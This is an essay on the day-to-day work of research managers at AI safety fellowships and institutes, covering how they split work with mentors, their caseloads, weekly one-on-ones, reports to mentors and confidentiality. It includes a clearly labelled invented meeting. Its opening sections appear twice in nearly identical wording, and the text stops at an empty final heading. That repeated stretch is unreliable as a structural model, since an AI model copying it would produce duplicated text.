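# Day-to-day practices of research managers at AI safety organizations

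## Who manages researchers at AI safety organizations, and what the job contains

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable and prevent them from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers examine the inside of models, test them for dangerous abilities or design ways to control them. Governance research concerns the laws, company rules and international agreements under which developers build AI. People do this work at nonprofit institutes, government bodies, universities and AI companies. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, fixed-term programmes that often last two or three months, where each fellow carries out a project under an established researcher.

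A research manager supports researchers' progress, planning and working conditions, and may or may not also direct the research. This definition is broad because employers use the title for different jobs. At a fellowship programme, the research manager usually works beside a mentor, the senior researcher who directs the content of the fellow's project. At a permanent institute, the research manager may look after salaried researchers and systems such as onboarding and quality control. In the safety team of an AI company, the nearest equivalent is usually the team lead, who directs the research and manages the people doing it, often without the title of research manager.

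Fellowship programmes have published by far the most about the job. Permanent nonprofits have mostly published job advertisements, which show what an employer hopes for and not how the weeks actually go. Almost nothing as detailed as the fellowship accounts seems to be public from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, or from the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's AI Security Institute is a partial exception, since Cameron Holmes left MATS, a large AI safety fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, to continue in research management there. Holmes's *About my Job* is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of the work, but it describes the job at MATS. It covers London in 2025, and mostly the extension phase, the months after the main programme in which fellows continue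 with less contact with their mentor.

### What the mentor does and what the research manager does

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England. After the 2023 programme, two of its staff, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, described how mentors and research managers divide the work. The mentor adjusts the project's scope before the fellowship starts, then discusses the subject matter with the fellow and comments on the output. Research managers start earlier because ERA accepts fellows who have no mentor yet. They hire the fellows, advise on research proposals and help find suitable mentors. During the programme, they track progress, help clear bottlenecks, improve communication between mentor and fellow, and give additional advice on the project or the field.

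Much of the early work goes into the project's theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research might reduce some risk. ERA's managers spent one to three hours per fellow in meetings on this before or early in the fellowship, and another hour or two reading documents. This helped when a project changed course, because the fellow could see from the written reasoning which assumption had failed and start again from there.

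Other fellowships divide the work between research managers and supervisors or mentors in nearly the same way. GovAI, an institute in London for research on AI governance, runs three-month fellowships in which fellows choose a project in the first two weeks and carry it out in the next ten. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the research manager is responsible for setting goals and timelines and supports both the project and the job search afterwards, while a supervisor has primary responsibility for feedback on the work. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a mentor and separate weekly support from a research manager on scoping, career planning and blockers, which are obstacles to a researcher's next step that someone else could help remove. In *My reflections on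 doing a research fellowship*, a fellow described the weekly mentor meetings as central and the research manager as someone to discuss execution with, who checked that process, time management and overall trajectory were on track.

The line between managing research and shaping it is less clear once a project is under way. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a Massachusetts nonprofit that runs its own fellowships, tells applicants in *Research Manager, AI Safety* that mentors and fellows own the research directions and objectives. It also wants the research manager to help with debugging, literature, data collection and experimental methods, and it allows co-authorship if the mentor and fellow agree. Someone who does all of that is shaping the research, whatever their formal role. ERA's later advertisement, *AI Research Managers*, offers some hires a direct mentoring role. Holmes also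 lists research supervision among the services, as "pseudo-mentorship", and finds more room for it in the extension phase. This makes sense because the mentor is around less then. ERA likewise reported that the value fellows got from a research manager depended partly on how available their mentor was.

The argument for splitting the job is that mentors are scarce. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, argues in a recruitment post by three current and former MATS research managers that the field is growing so fast that good mentorship is a serious bottleneck. Taking work off mentors then lets the same number of them serve more people, or serve them better. Holmes describes condensing meeting notes into a progress update with anything sensitive taken out, helping fellows prepare demonstrations for their mentor, planning milestones and sometimes running the project management sessions,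 so that the mentor's time with the fellow can go to the research.

A fellow with both a mentor and a research manager has two people commenting on the same project, and they can want different things from it. ERA recorded one case in which a fellow and a research manager had different levels of ambition for a project, though this caused no major problem. It also recorded proposals for more meetings where the fellow, mentor and research manager are all present.

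### What a research manager offers

Holmes presents the list of services as an aspiration. Fellows need different things, and with some the relationship is only a short weekly progress check.

The most managerial parts of the job are planning the project, setting weekly goals and running daily stand-ups, which are short meetings or written updates in which people report what they are working on. Related tasks include coaching on longer-term goals, checking on well-being and what Holmes calls productivity debugging, which means working out why someone is getting less done than they could. Holmes may also comment on whether a research direction is tractable and serves the ultimate goals of AI safety, suggest experiments, and review papers and blog posts. Other tasks include career help, from laying out options to mock interviews, and introductions to possible collaborators. The job also involves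 logistics, which at MATS includes computing resources and reimbursements.

MATS staff have used a device borrowed from role-playing games to think about who is good at which part. Each research manager spreads 15 skill points over four areas. Holmes put six into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching, and reports that colleagues came up with very different allocations. The exercise has a practical use, since a manager who knows the shape of their own skills can work out quickly which of a fellow's needs they can meet. In its current hiring, for a January 2027 start, MATS sorts the strengths it wants in another way. MATS's *Research Manager* names four kinds of expertise:

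- theory, for feedback on research direction and on how the work might have an impact;
- engineering, for making fellows better research engineers and building internal tools;
- management, for structure and accountability, and for helping mentors manage people;
- communication, for getting the research across to influential audiences.

Jeffrey Heninger, another MATS research manager, makes the same point in terms of what fellows need. Some benefit most when he engages with the details of their topic, some from scheduling and project management, and some from having someone to talk to about how hard the programme is.

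People who have done the job disagree about how much technical knowledge it takes. Holmes found that a manager often doesn't need to understand a fellow's work deeply. A manager can contribute while treating the project as little more than a name, by asking about priorities, collaboration and what the fellow is unsure of. Holmes does consider it important to have a broad grasp of the research landscape and an interest in keeping up with it. The MATS recruitment post is stricter, stating that a friendly and supportive person with no technical background can't do the job and that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. GovAI lists research experience as a strong plus but not a requirement.

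I suspect both sides are describing real fellows.

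## Who manages researchers at AI safety organizations, and what the job contains

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable and prevent them from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers examine the inside of models, test them for dangerous abilities or design ways to control them. Governance researchers study the laws, company rules and international agreements under which developers build AI. Both kinds of researcher work at nonprofit institutes, government bodies, universities and AI companies. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, fixed-term programmes that often last two or three months, where each fellow carries out a project under an established researcher.

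A research manager supports researchers' progress, planning and working conditions, and may also direct the research. This definition is broad because employers use the title for different jobs. At a fellowship programme, the research manager usually works beside a mentor, the senior researcher who directs the content of the fellow's project. At a permanent institute, the research manager may look after salaried researchers and systems such as onboarding and quality control. In an AI company's safety team, the nearest equivalent is usually the team lead, who directs the research and manages the people doing it, often without the title of research manager.

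Fellowship programmes have published by far the most about the job. Permanent nonprofits have mostly published job advertisements, which describe what an employer wants rather than how the work is done day to day. Almost nothing as detailed seems to be public from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, or from the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also published little. *About my Job*, by Cameron Holmes, is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of the work. It describes Holmes's job at MATS, an AI safety fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, which Holmes left for a research management post at the AI Security Institute. The account covers London in 2025, and mostly the extension phase, the months after the main programme in which fellows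 continue with less contact with their mentor.

### What the mentor does and what the research manager does

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England. After the 2023 programme, two of its staff, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, described how it divides work between mentors and research managers. The mentor adjusts the project's scope before the fellowship starts, then discusses the subject matter with the fellow and comments on the output. Research managers start earlier because ERA accepts fellows who have no mentor yet. They hire the fellows, advise on the research proposals and help to find suitable mentors. During the programme, they track progress, help to clear bottlenecks, improve communication between mentor and fellow, and give additional advice on the project or the field.

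Much of the early work goes into the project's theory of change, the steps by which the research might reduce some risk. ERA's managers spent one to three hours per fellow in meetings on this, and another hour or two reading documents. This helped when a project changed course, because having the reasoning on paper made it easier to see which assumption had failed and where to start again.

Other fellowships divide the work between mentors and research managers in nearly the same way. GovAI, an institute in London for research on AI governance, runs three-month fellowships in which fellows choose a project in the first two weeks and carry it out in the next ten. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the research manager makes sure that fellows set clear goals and timelines, and supports both their projects and their job searches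 afterwards. A supervisor has primary responsibility for feedback on the work. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a mentor and separate weekly support from a research manager on scoping, career planning and blockers (anything that stops a researcher from taking the next step and that someone else could help remove). *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes the same split from a fellow's perspective. The weekly mentor meetings were central, while the research manager was a sounding board for execution and checked that the fellow's process, time management and overall trajectory were on track.

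The line between managing research and shaping it is less clear once a project is under way. *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a job advertisement from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a Massachusetts nonprofit that runs its own fellowships, says that mentors and fellows own the research directions and objectives. CBAI also wants the research manager to help with debugging, literature, data collection and experimental methods, and allows co-authorship if the mentor and fellow agree. A person who does all of that is shaping the research, even if mentors and fellows formally own its direction. ERA's advertisement *AI Research Managers* goes further and mentions a possible direct mentoring role. Holmes also lists research supervision among the services, under the label "pseudo-mentorship", and finds more room for it in the extension phase, which makes sense because the mentor is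 around less. ERA likewise thought that the value fellows got from a research manager probably depended in part on how available their mentor was.

The case for splitting the job rests on the scarcity of mentors. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, argues in a recruitment post by current and former MATS research managers that the field is growing fast enough for good mentorship to be a serious bottleneck. Taking work off mentors lets the same number of them support more people, or support them better. Holmes's examples are condensing meeting notes into a progress update after removing anything sensitive, helping fellows prepare demonstrations for their mentor, planning milestones and sometimes running project management sessions. The mentor can then spend their time with the fellow on the research.

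One drawback of this arrangement is that the two people commenting on a fellow's project can want different things from it. ERA recorded one mild case, in which a fellow and a research manager had different levels of ambition for a project, but no major problem followed. Some ERA fellows also asked for more frequent joint meetings with their mentor and research manager.

### What a research manager offers

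Holmes presents the list of services as an aspiration. Every fellow needs something different, and with some the relationship shrinks to a short weekly progress check.

The most managerial tasks on the list are planning the project, setting weekly goals, and either running daily stand-ups, short meetings in which people report what they are working on, or collecting written updates instead. Related tasks are coaching on longer-term goals, checking on well-being, and what Holmes calls productivity debugging, which means working out why someone is getting less done than they could. Holmes may also comment on whether a research direction is tractable and serves the ultimate goals of AI safety, suggest experiments, and review papers and blog posts. The list also includes career help, from laying out options to mock interviews, and introductions to possible collaborators. The last item is logistics,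 which at MATS includes reimbursements and access to computing.

MATS staff have used a device from role-playing games to think about who is good at which part. Each research manager spreads 15 skill points over four areas. Holmes put six into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching, and reports that colleagues came up with very different allocations. The exercise has a practical use, since a manager who knows the shape of their own skills can work out quickly which of a fellow's needs they can meet. In its current hiring, for a January 2027 start, MATS sorts the strengths it wants in another way. MATS's *Research Manager* names four kinds of expertise:

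- theory, for feedback on research direction and on how the work might have an impact;
- engineering, for making fellows better research engineers and building internal tools;
- management, for structure and accountability, and for helping mentors manage people;
- communication, for getting the research across to influential audiences.

Jeffrey Heninger, another MATS research manager, makes a similar point about what helps fellows. He says some benefit most from discussing their topic with him in detail, some from help with scheduling and project management, and some from having someone to talk to about how hard the programme is.

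People who have done the job disagree about how much technical knowledge it takes. Holmes found that a manager doesn't always need to understand a fellow's work deeply. A manager can treat the project as little more than a name and still contribute by asking about priorities, collaboration and what the fellow is unsure of. Holmes does consider a broad grasp of the research landscape important, along with an interest in keeping up with it. MATS is stricter. Its recruitment post says that friendliness and support without any technical background are not enough, and that research managers often have advanced technical degrees. GovAI lists research experience as a strong plus but not a requirement.

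People who disagree about whether research managers need subject knowledge are probably each right about some fellows. In ERA's experience, a research manager's knowledge of the subject profoundly shaped some projects and mattered much less to others, and the difference seemed to depend on the mentor and the type of project. A manager needs no expertise to ask what a fellow would drop if they had half the time, but usually needs it to notice that a planned experiment can't tell two hypotheses apart.

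### Permanent institutes

Räuker and Futerman point to differences between managing fellows and permanent staff. A fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks leaves little time for a researcher's overall growth, and unlike an employer who wants to retain researchers, the programme does not need to keep fellows content for years. ERA was also agnostic about research agendas, so its managers thought little about how one project fitted with the next.

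GovAI's own research staff are an example of the permanent kind. The institute advertised for someone to manage them in *Research Manager* (2025), when it had about 15 full-time researchers and expected more than 25 within a year or two. The new manager would hold regular one-on-one meetings with the Research Scholars, who stay for a year, and "potentially" with others. The manager would also oversee onboarding and the allocation of mentors, track goals for individuals and research streams, work with an editor on quality control and publication, organize seminars and retreats, and look after researchers on secondment elsewhere. A fellowship manager does some of these things, but they take up a much larger part of GovAI's job description.

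The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. Its *Open Position*, from 2026, describes a part-time research manager for "Research Affiliates", who do conceptual research without a line manager, the person formally responsible for an employee's work, performance and development. Affiliates have weekly one-on-ones by default but can opt out, and they choose what kind of support they want. The options resemble Holmes's: feedback, planning, accountability, unblocking, careers, introductions and work habits. But affiliates have no mentor, so the research manager is their main source of regular support and also helps prevent the isolation of independent work.

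CLR is unusually explicit that its research manager does not line-manage anyone, set research direction, run the programme or answer for any researcher's performance. It also promises not to ask the research manager to tell line managers or the managing director anything the research manager would not share with the researcher.

That promise can affect whether researchers admit they are stuck. At MATS, information goes further up. According to its December 2025 advertisement *Senior Research Manager*, senior research managers meet a director every week and discuss fellows and projects at risk. At GovAI, the person who holds one-on-ones with the Research Scholars also coordinates their applications for permanent research posts. An early warning can get a struggling researcher more help, but knowing that a manager may pass on problems can also give the researcher a reason to say that everything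 is going fine. None of the three organizations has published evidence on which effect is stronger.

CLR and CBAI also judge the work differently. CLR plans to check whether meetings happen as often as agreed and whether feedback arrives within about a working week, to survey affiliates on how useful they find it, and to rely on the managing director's judgement for quality. CBAI judges research managers by their fellows' accomplishments, such as papers and jobs. These are easier to see, but they depend on the talent of the fellows the programme selected as well as on the manager's contribution.

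### Caseloads and the hours they take

Two more caseload figures come from machine-written summaries of job advertisements on the Effective Altruism opportunities board. Neither summary names the employer. *Research Manager, AI Governance* is a part-time post in London, and *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* is a part-time post in Cambridge or remote. Both had deadlines in April 2026.

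| Role | Caseload per research manager | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| CLR, research affiliates | 4, in its worked example | 11–17 hours a week, including events |
| *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* | 5–8 projects | about 5–20 hours a week |
| MATS, fellows | about 6, as Filan supposes for a calculation | full-time |
| *Research Manager, AI Governance* | 8–14 fellows | part-time |
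| GovAI, seasonal fellows | about 15 | full-time |

Each senior research manager at MATS initially leads three or four research managers, who together support roughly 20 to 64 fellows. With four managers, that is 5 to 16 fellows each, so Filan's six is near the low end of that range. CBAI gives no caseload figure.

According to Holmes's figures, each fellow takes about 30 minutes of meetings and 60 minutes of follow-up a week. The follow-up covers comments on drafts, notes for the mentor, applications, logistics and arguing the fellow's case within MATS. Six fellows therefore take about 9 hours a week, and twelve take about 18, which is 45% of the 40-hour week that MATS advertises.

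ERA also reported 90 minutes, but with the split reversed, at an hour of meeting and half an hour of preparation. Its managers also reported optional time each week, with up to 30 minutes commenting on work, up to an hour discussing ideas and careers, up to an hour of chance conversation and up to half an hour on Slack. CLR guesses 2 to 3 hours per researcher.

| Basis | Hours per person per week | 6 people | 12 people |
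|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | 1.5 | 9 | 18 |
| ERA, meeting and preparation only | 1.5 | 9 | 18 |
| CLR | 2–3 | 12–18 | 24–36 |
| ERA, with every extra at its maximum | 4.5 | 27 | 54 |

No fellow is likely to need every extra at its maximum every week, so the bottom row is an upper limit. The range still shows how much caseload determines the kind of support a manager can offer. GovAI's 15 fellows would take 22.5 hours a week at Holmes's rate and 45 at CLR's upper figure, which is more than a full-time manager who also selects fellows and runs events could supply. This is consistent with GovAI leaving feedback on fellows' work mainly to supervisors.

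Other work fills the remaining hours. CBAI reserves 30% of the post for reading groups, speaker events and other programme work. Holmes spent less than half the week on direct research management, but as a senior research manager Holmes had half as many fellows as before and also supervised other research managers, ran events and looked for office space. ERA's managers had another one or two hours per fellow after the programme to comment on the final deliverables.

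Holmes also calls the follow-up time "lumpy", which the averages don't show. Fellows on one programme tend to share deadlines. If a deadline triples the follow-up for a week, a manager with six fellows has 21 hours of it, and a manager with twelve has 42, more than a full working week before any other duty. CBAI warns applicants that active fellowship periods are intense and that the pace drops considerably between them. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* recommends a shared dashboard only for managers with more than a handful of researchers. Unlike private notes, a dashboard lets supporting staff see the important observations too.

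## One-on-one meetings and the weekly report

A one-on-one is a regular private meeting between a manager and one researcher. Holmes's last about half an hour. Much of the week's follow-up work starts in these meetings, where the manager hears which draft needs comments, which request has stalled and what the mentor ought to know. At MATS, the manager also turns part of the conversation into a weekly report, a short summary of fellows' progress and problems for their mentor. Most of the hard choices are about how much of the conversation to include.

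### What happens in half an hour

According to *About my Job*, in a typical week the manager checks on progress and well-being, talks through the latest results and helps to plan the next experiments. Holmes also tries to find the weak points in a fellow's proposals before the fellow spends a week on them. The two set goals for the following week and prepare for the meeting with the mentor by working out what the fellow is unsure of and what input the fellow needs. Some weeks they spend part of the time on a MATS milestone, such as the research plan every fellow submits, or on an administrative problem.

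ERA's longer meetings covered much the same ground, mainly current bottlenecks, progress on last week's tasks and goals for the next week. Räuker and Futerman advise holding the meeting in a fixed slot every week and starting on a light note. They say the manager should send or prepare an agenda beforehand and avoid adding items on the spot, so that the fellow can come prepared. The manager should also lead the meeting and take notes, then ask whether the fellow wants to add anything to them.

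Most ERA managers adapted their agendas from a template. The agenda for the second week of the 2023 programme began with pressing questions, then covered the upcoming midpoint presentation. Managers were to stress that content mattered more than polished slides. The remaining items were how the fellow's goals had changed since the start, open time for whatever the fellow found useful, and concrete deliverables for the next week.

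Weekly goals are partly meant to counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. ERA's managers recall fellows who expected to write a section in a day, and one plan that wrongly assumed a software library already had the code it needed. A fellow who has to say next week's deliverable aloud to someone who remembers last week's is more likely to catch such mistakes early. But weekly goals can crowd out larger ones, and some ERA fellows wished their managers had reminded them more often of the ambitious goals they started with.

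Preparing for the mentor meeting matters because mentor time is scarce. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) estimates it at roughly one to two hours a week for the technical side of a fellow's research. A fellow who spends the first 20 minutes of an hour-long meeting reconstructing the week has used a third of it.

### An invented meeting

The people and results in this example are invented. Mara is in the fifth week of a ten-week fellowship. She is studying whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, can separate true statements from false ones. Her research manager, Tom, knows what a probe is but has never trained one. They meet on Thursday, and Mara sees her mentor on Friday.

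Tom opens by asking how the week has been, and Mara says it was fine. He remembers that she had planned to take Sunday off and asks whether she did. She didn't, and she has been working past midnight since.

They turn to last week's goals. Mara has trained her probe on statements about geography, where it gets 91% of new examples right. On medical statements, the same probe gets 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. She hasn't started the introduction to her paper.

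Mara wants to repeat everything on a larger model next week. Tom asks what she would conclude if the larger model also gave 56%. She thinks about it and says she wouldn't know. The probe might have picked up something peculiar to geography, or the labels on the medical statements might be wrong, and the result wouldn't rule out either explanation. As quicker checks, she suggests reading 50 of the medical statements herself and training a fresh probe on the medical data. If the fresh probe does well, the labels are probably usable and the problem is in transferring a probe from one subject to another.

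Tom asks what she plans to show her mentor tomorrow. Mara describes the geography result and stops. When he asks about the medical one, she says she would like to fix it first. He asks what she thinks would happen if her mentor saw it now. She is worried about getting into the extension phase, since her mentor's endorsement counts towards it. They agree that she will bring both results and the two checks, and ask whether a probe that works on one subject would be worth writing up, which only her mentor can answer.

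Then they settle the goals. Mara will read the 50 statements before tomorrow's meeting, which should take an hour. She expects to train the medical probe in a day. Tom asks how long the geography probe took, and the answer is four days, mostly spent preparing data. They set the deadline for Wednesday, drop the larger model for now and move the introduction to the following week. Mara will take Sunday off.

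Last, Tom asks what he may pass on. Mara is happy for her mentor to read about both results but not about her sleep or her worry over the endorsement. Tom's entry in the weekly report reads:

> Mara's probe is 91% accurate on geography statements but only 56% on medical ones, against 50% for guessing. She is checking whether bad labels or a failure to transfer explains the drop. She would like to know if you think a result limited to one subject is worth writing up. She doesn't need any more compute.

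Tom contributed little technical knowledge to this meeting. He remembered points from the week before, asked what a result would mean, and noticed that a number mentioned earlier in the conversation had later been left out.

### Why a weekly conversation might help

The best-known argument for these meetings comes from outside AI safety. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of one-on-ones*, Ben Kuhn describes offering weekly research check-ins to his partner, Eve Bigaj, who was unhappy in a philosophy PhD. He modeled them on the regular one-on-ones that managers held with the people who reported to them at Wave, the technology company where he led an engineering team. Kuhn knew nothing about Bigaj's subjects, aesthetics and the philosophy of mathematics, but she thinks the check-ins shortened her dissertation by about a year, or roughly 25% by Kuhn's estimate.

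She explains that the meetings forced her to set longer-term goals and then choose work that served them, when she would otherwise have got bogged down in whatever was in front of her. Kuhn adds that specialists have many problems unrelated to their specialty, and an outsider can help with those. He still thinks the ideal person for the job is someone who understands the work well enough to comment on it, and he stepped in because nobody who understood it seemed to be paying enough attention.

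Kuhn thinks caring matters most. Many people, including Bigaj, have tried meeting an "accountability buddy" to discuss progress on their goals, but he thinks this rarely works as well. He thought about Bigaj's progress more than anything else, so he had more useful things to say about it.

In his own meetings at Wave, Kuhn also found it valuable to discuss the root cause of any disagreement with his manager. This corrected whoever was wrong and made each of them better at predicting what the other would think. He found it useful to raise anything he felt uncertain about, too, even if it had no bearing on his daily work. The founders learned from these questions, since he was sometimes worried about a project only because they had forgotten to announce its progress. A weekly report can similarly help a mentor notice that a fellow has misunderstood why the project changed direction.

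I wouldn't apply the 25% figure to a fellowship. It is one person's estimate of her own speed, with no comparison, and the manager was her partner. She also started with very little support. Kuhn says that students in many departments are lucky to see their adviser more than once a month, whereas MATS mentors meet their fellows at least weekly, which leaves less for a research manager to add. A manager with six or twelve fellows also can't give each project the same attention. One ERA fellow felt that their manager wasn't very invested in the project, apparently because the two had different worldviews, although this did not much reduce the fellow's satisfaction with the programme.

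Kuhn's points about goals and general problems carry over better, because discussing these topics requires only a regular meeting and someone who asks about them.

However, a manager can only help with what comes up. Avery Griffin, who went through MATS as a researcher and later worked there as a research manager, needed to find out in a 30-minute conversation how a person was doing, including what they were thinking about but not necessarily telling their manager. Griffin describes this as a rare skill that great research managers develop and links it to being able to model other people's thinking, but gives no technique for it.

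*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, quotes an unnamed fellow whose manager kept asking questions to find out exactly what was slowing the fellow down. During one of these conversations, the fellow realised that the cause was at least partly an almost constant lack of sleep, which a progress update would not have mentioned. Another fellow valued a manager who got them to do things they had been putting off and then checked that they had done them.

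The skill depends on trust as well as good questions. According to the handbook of TTS, a technology office in the US government, the fundamental purpose of one-on-ones is to build a relationship, because managers can better help people who feel comfortable asking for help. For a fellow, that comfort depends a good deal on who the manager shares their answers with.

### How MATS made the check-in compulsory

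Until 2023, MATS instead offered Scholar Support, which let fellows book one-on-one sessions with a coach on research planning, careers, productivity and communication. The coaches took over some of what mentors would otherwise do, such as brainstorming and settling conflicts between fellows. They normally met only with fellows and MATS's leadership, and had little contact with mentors.

The sessions were optional, and fellows used them very unevenly. In the summer of 2023, according to Rocket and colleagues, 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one meeting and 35 booked more than one. There were 197 meetings over the eight-week research phase, totaling 160 hours, and ten fellows accounted for half of those hours. Eleven fellows never came. Some of them surely didn't need to, but when meetings are optional, a manager can't tell a fellow who is doing well from one who is stuck and embarrassed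 about it, since neither books a meeting.

During the extension phase that autumn, MATS's programme coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, one of the mentors, tried another arrangement. Each of Perez's fellows had a compulsory weekly check-in with a member of MATS staff, who asked four questions:

- how the project was going;
- what the main bottlenecks were;
- whether anything had changed in the fellow's use of computing or need for it;
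- whether the fellow had feedback for Perez that week.

The research manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. The questions are narrower than Holmes's later list, with nothing about well-being or goals for the coming week. Scholar Support had concentrated on matters such as time management and accountability, and MATS wanted the meeting to deal more directly with the research. The fourth question is unusual because a fellow with a complaint about a mentor normally has to decide whether it is serious enough to raise, and a standing weekly question removes that decision.

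Perez said that the notes gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins with the fellows, and that he only wished they had started sooner. MATS made research management its main form of support for the winter 2023-24 programme.

Under Scholar Support, two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both fellows said the mentor's comments on drafts came too late, each coach would hear the complaint only once. Under the new arrangement, one research manager works with all of a mentor's fellows, so the manager would hear the complaint twice in a week and have a regular channel for raising it. Rocket and colleagues describe a mentor in the winter programme who replaced group meetings with individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows. The manager also gets to know the mentor's aims, which helps when those aims change mid-programme.

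A MATS staff member who commented on the winter retrospective attributed the gain to research managers offering support to every fellow working with a mentor, rather than waiting for fellows to bring them problems. That is plausible, but MATS also made the meetings compulsory, shared their contents with mentors and gave each mentor's fellows a single manager, so it's unclear from the pilot which change was responsible. The main published evidence that the pilot helped is one mentor's enthusiasm in the extension phase, when mentors see their fellows less often and have more to learn from someone else's notes. Fellows were equally likely to recommend Scholar Support in summer and research management in winter, giving each an average score of 7.9 out of 10.

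The report is especially useful to remote mentors, because a research manager who shares an office with the fellows can see things that don't come up on a video call and pass on enough context for the mentor to use the next call well.

### What the mentor gets to know

Mentors evaluate their fellows. At MATS, the executive team decides who enters the extension phase, and mentors' endorsements are among the main things it considers, along with outside funding and grades for the research plan. In the winter programme, 50 fellows applied for the extension, and MATS had accepted 36 when it published its figures. Mentors may also give their opinion to grantmakers. So when a fellow tells their mentor that they have been stuck for two weeks, they are telling someone whose opinion can affect whether they stay.

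Asking for help can also look like weakness. Every fellow now has a research manager by default, so attending the meeting doesn't reveal how a fellow is doing. Rocket and colleagues give this as one reason to keep research managers even where mentors would be willing to do the same work.

Scholar Support handled this problem with an "air gap", meaning that coaches did not share what they heard with the people who evaluated fellows, including mentors. This protected fellows who wanted to talk, but a coach might know for weeks that a fellow had misunderstood the mentor's plan and be unable to tell the mentor. By the end of summer 2023, the coaches thought it plausible that strict confidentiality "leaves too much value on the table". Mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing, and support staff could help fellows more if they knew what the mentor wanted.

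MATS replaced the air gap with a plan for winter in which research managers would summarise blockers, project directions and broader trends for mentors if the fellow agreed. Holmes removes anything sensitive before sending notes on. The commenter who wrote the reports for Perez used to let fellows edit them first, which is probably the clearest form of consent because the fellow then knows exactly what the mentor will read.

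Relying on consent has a weakness, because the fellow with the most to hide is also the most likely to cut the report down to something harmless. Fellows must attend the meetings but can still withhold information. In the invented meeting, Mara agreed to share a disappointing result only after Tom had asked about it directly and helped her turn it into a question. If he had just asked what he could pass on, she might have offered only the 91%.

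Fellows and mentors want somewhat different things from a manager. One fellow in the winter programme said the most useful part was having someone to talk to safely about dilemmas and confusions. One mentor liked getting updates from another person as a check on anything the fellow wasn't saying directly. Another said the manager's weekly meetings brought out small doubts and dissatisfactions that would otherwise have emerged much later or never, so the mentor could deal with them at the next meeting. A manager can usually satisfy both sides by encouraging the fellow to raise the problem with the mentor. When the fellow refuses, I think the manager should usually keep the confidence, because a manager who breaks one even once will hear much less afterwards, and so will the mentor.

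A fellow might worry about being judged by the executive team as well as the mentor, since the executive team decides on extensions. To decide how frank to be, the fellow needs to know both what reaches MATS's leadership and what goes into the weekly report. Staff can share some information without names, as Holmes's London team did in weekly sessions where research managers discussed anonymised cases of difficult situations, though in a small office people may well guess who is involved.

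MATS has a separate Community Manager for the most personal matters. Fellows can go to this person about conflicts with other fellows or their mentor, for emotional support, or for a referral to health services. MATS keeps these conversations apart from evaluation "when appropriate", so that fellows can seek help without fearing the consequences for themselves or others. The separation became more important once research managers started sending mentors weekly reports, because a fellow who has fallen out with a mentor may not want to discuss it with the person writing those reports.

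Most fellows rarely use this service. In the winter programme, 67% of fellows met the Community Manager just once, while a small number came often. The previous summer, about 15% of fellows accounted for most of the meetings. Fellows mentioned getting help when they felt overwhelmed, and one said the Community Manager had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break. Several who had never needed the service were glad it existed. MATS still listed a full-time Community Manager on its website in December 2025.

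The jobs of research manager and Community Manager overlap. Winter fellows credited research managers with emotional support and with resolving serious problems in group dynamics, and Holmes checks on well-being every week. People tend to confide in someone they already see regularly, so it is important for a research manager to say early on what they will keep private and to mention the Community Manager before a fellow needs one.

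Permanent teams can't easily copy this arrangement, because a line manager who runs the one-on-one both hears about the problem and judges the employee's performance. The Center on Long-Term Risk comes closest to the old air gap by promising its affiliates confidentiality. These affiliates have no mentor waiting for a report, so the promise is easier for the organisation to make than it would be for MATS.

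### Who should brief the mentor

Another objection to the weekly report, from a reader's comment on the winter retrospective, is that fellows don't learn to write updates if research managers write them. The reader suggested that managers move from writing the reports to helping fellows prepare their own as the programme goes on. The reader thought that "managing up", which here means a researcher keeping their mentor informed and getting what the researcher needs from the relationship, was among the most important soft skills for success in research.

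A MATS staff member agreed that managing up matters, and said it was one of the main subjects in the training of research managers, but disagreed about how much of fellows' time it should take. Fellows have ten weeks to finish a research project. They can learn general skills elsewhere, while MATS exists to provide deep technical work under an expert mentor. If someone else writes the report, fellows can spend more of those weeks on research. The staff member didn't want to put much concentrated effort into managing up during the main phase, and proposed a workshop towards its end or in the extension phase. One-on-ones late in the main phase could cover it too, if nothing more urgent came up.

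The commenter who had written Perez's reports replied that some of this was already happening. The commenter spent a fair amount of time helping fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors, and the fellows took part in the briefing by editing the reports.

I find the reply about time convincing for the first few weeks and weaker after that. A fellow who has just spent half an hour explaining the week to a research manager has done most of the thinking a report requires, and writing four sentences about it might take another ten minutes. The stronger reason for the manager to keep writing is that someone who has spoken to all of the mentor's fellows can include observations that no single fellow could supply. The mentor also wants a summary of progress, which the fellow could write and would learn from writing. A sensible division would be for fellows to take over their own summaries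 by the middle of the programme, while the manager adds a short note on anything several of them have in common.

Scarce time is a much weaker reason for a manager to write the updates when the researcher is permanent staff. Someone who will work with the same senior researcher for years will keep benefiting from learning to brief them well, and a manager who continues to write the updates gets in the way of that learning. In an ordinary job, a report by a third party can also look like surveillance.

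### How the meetings go wrong

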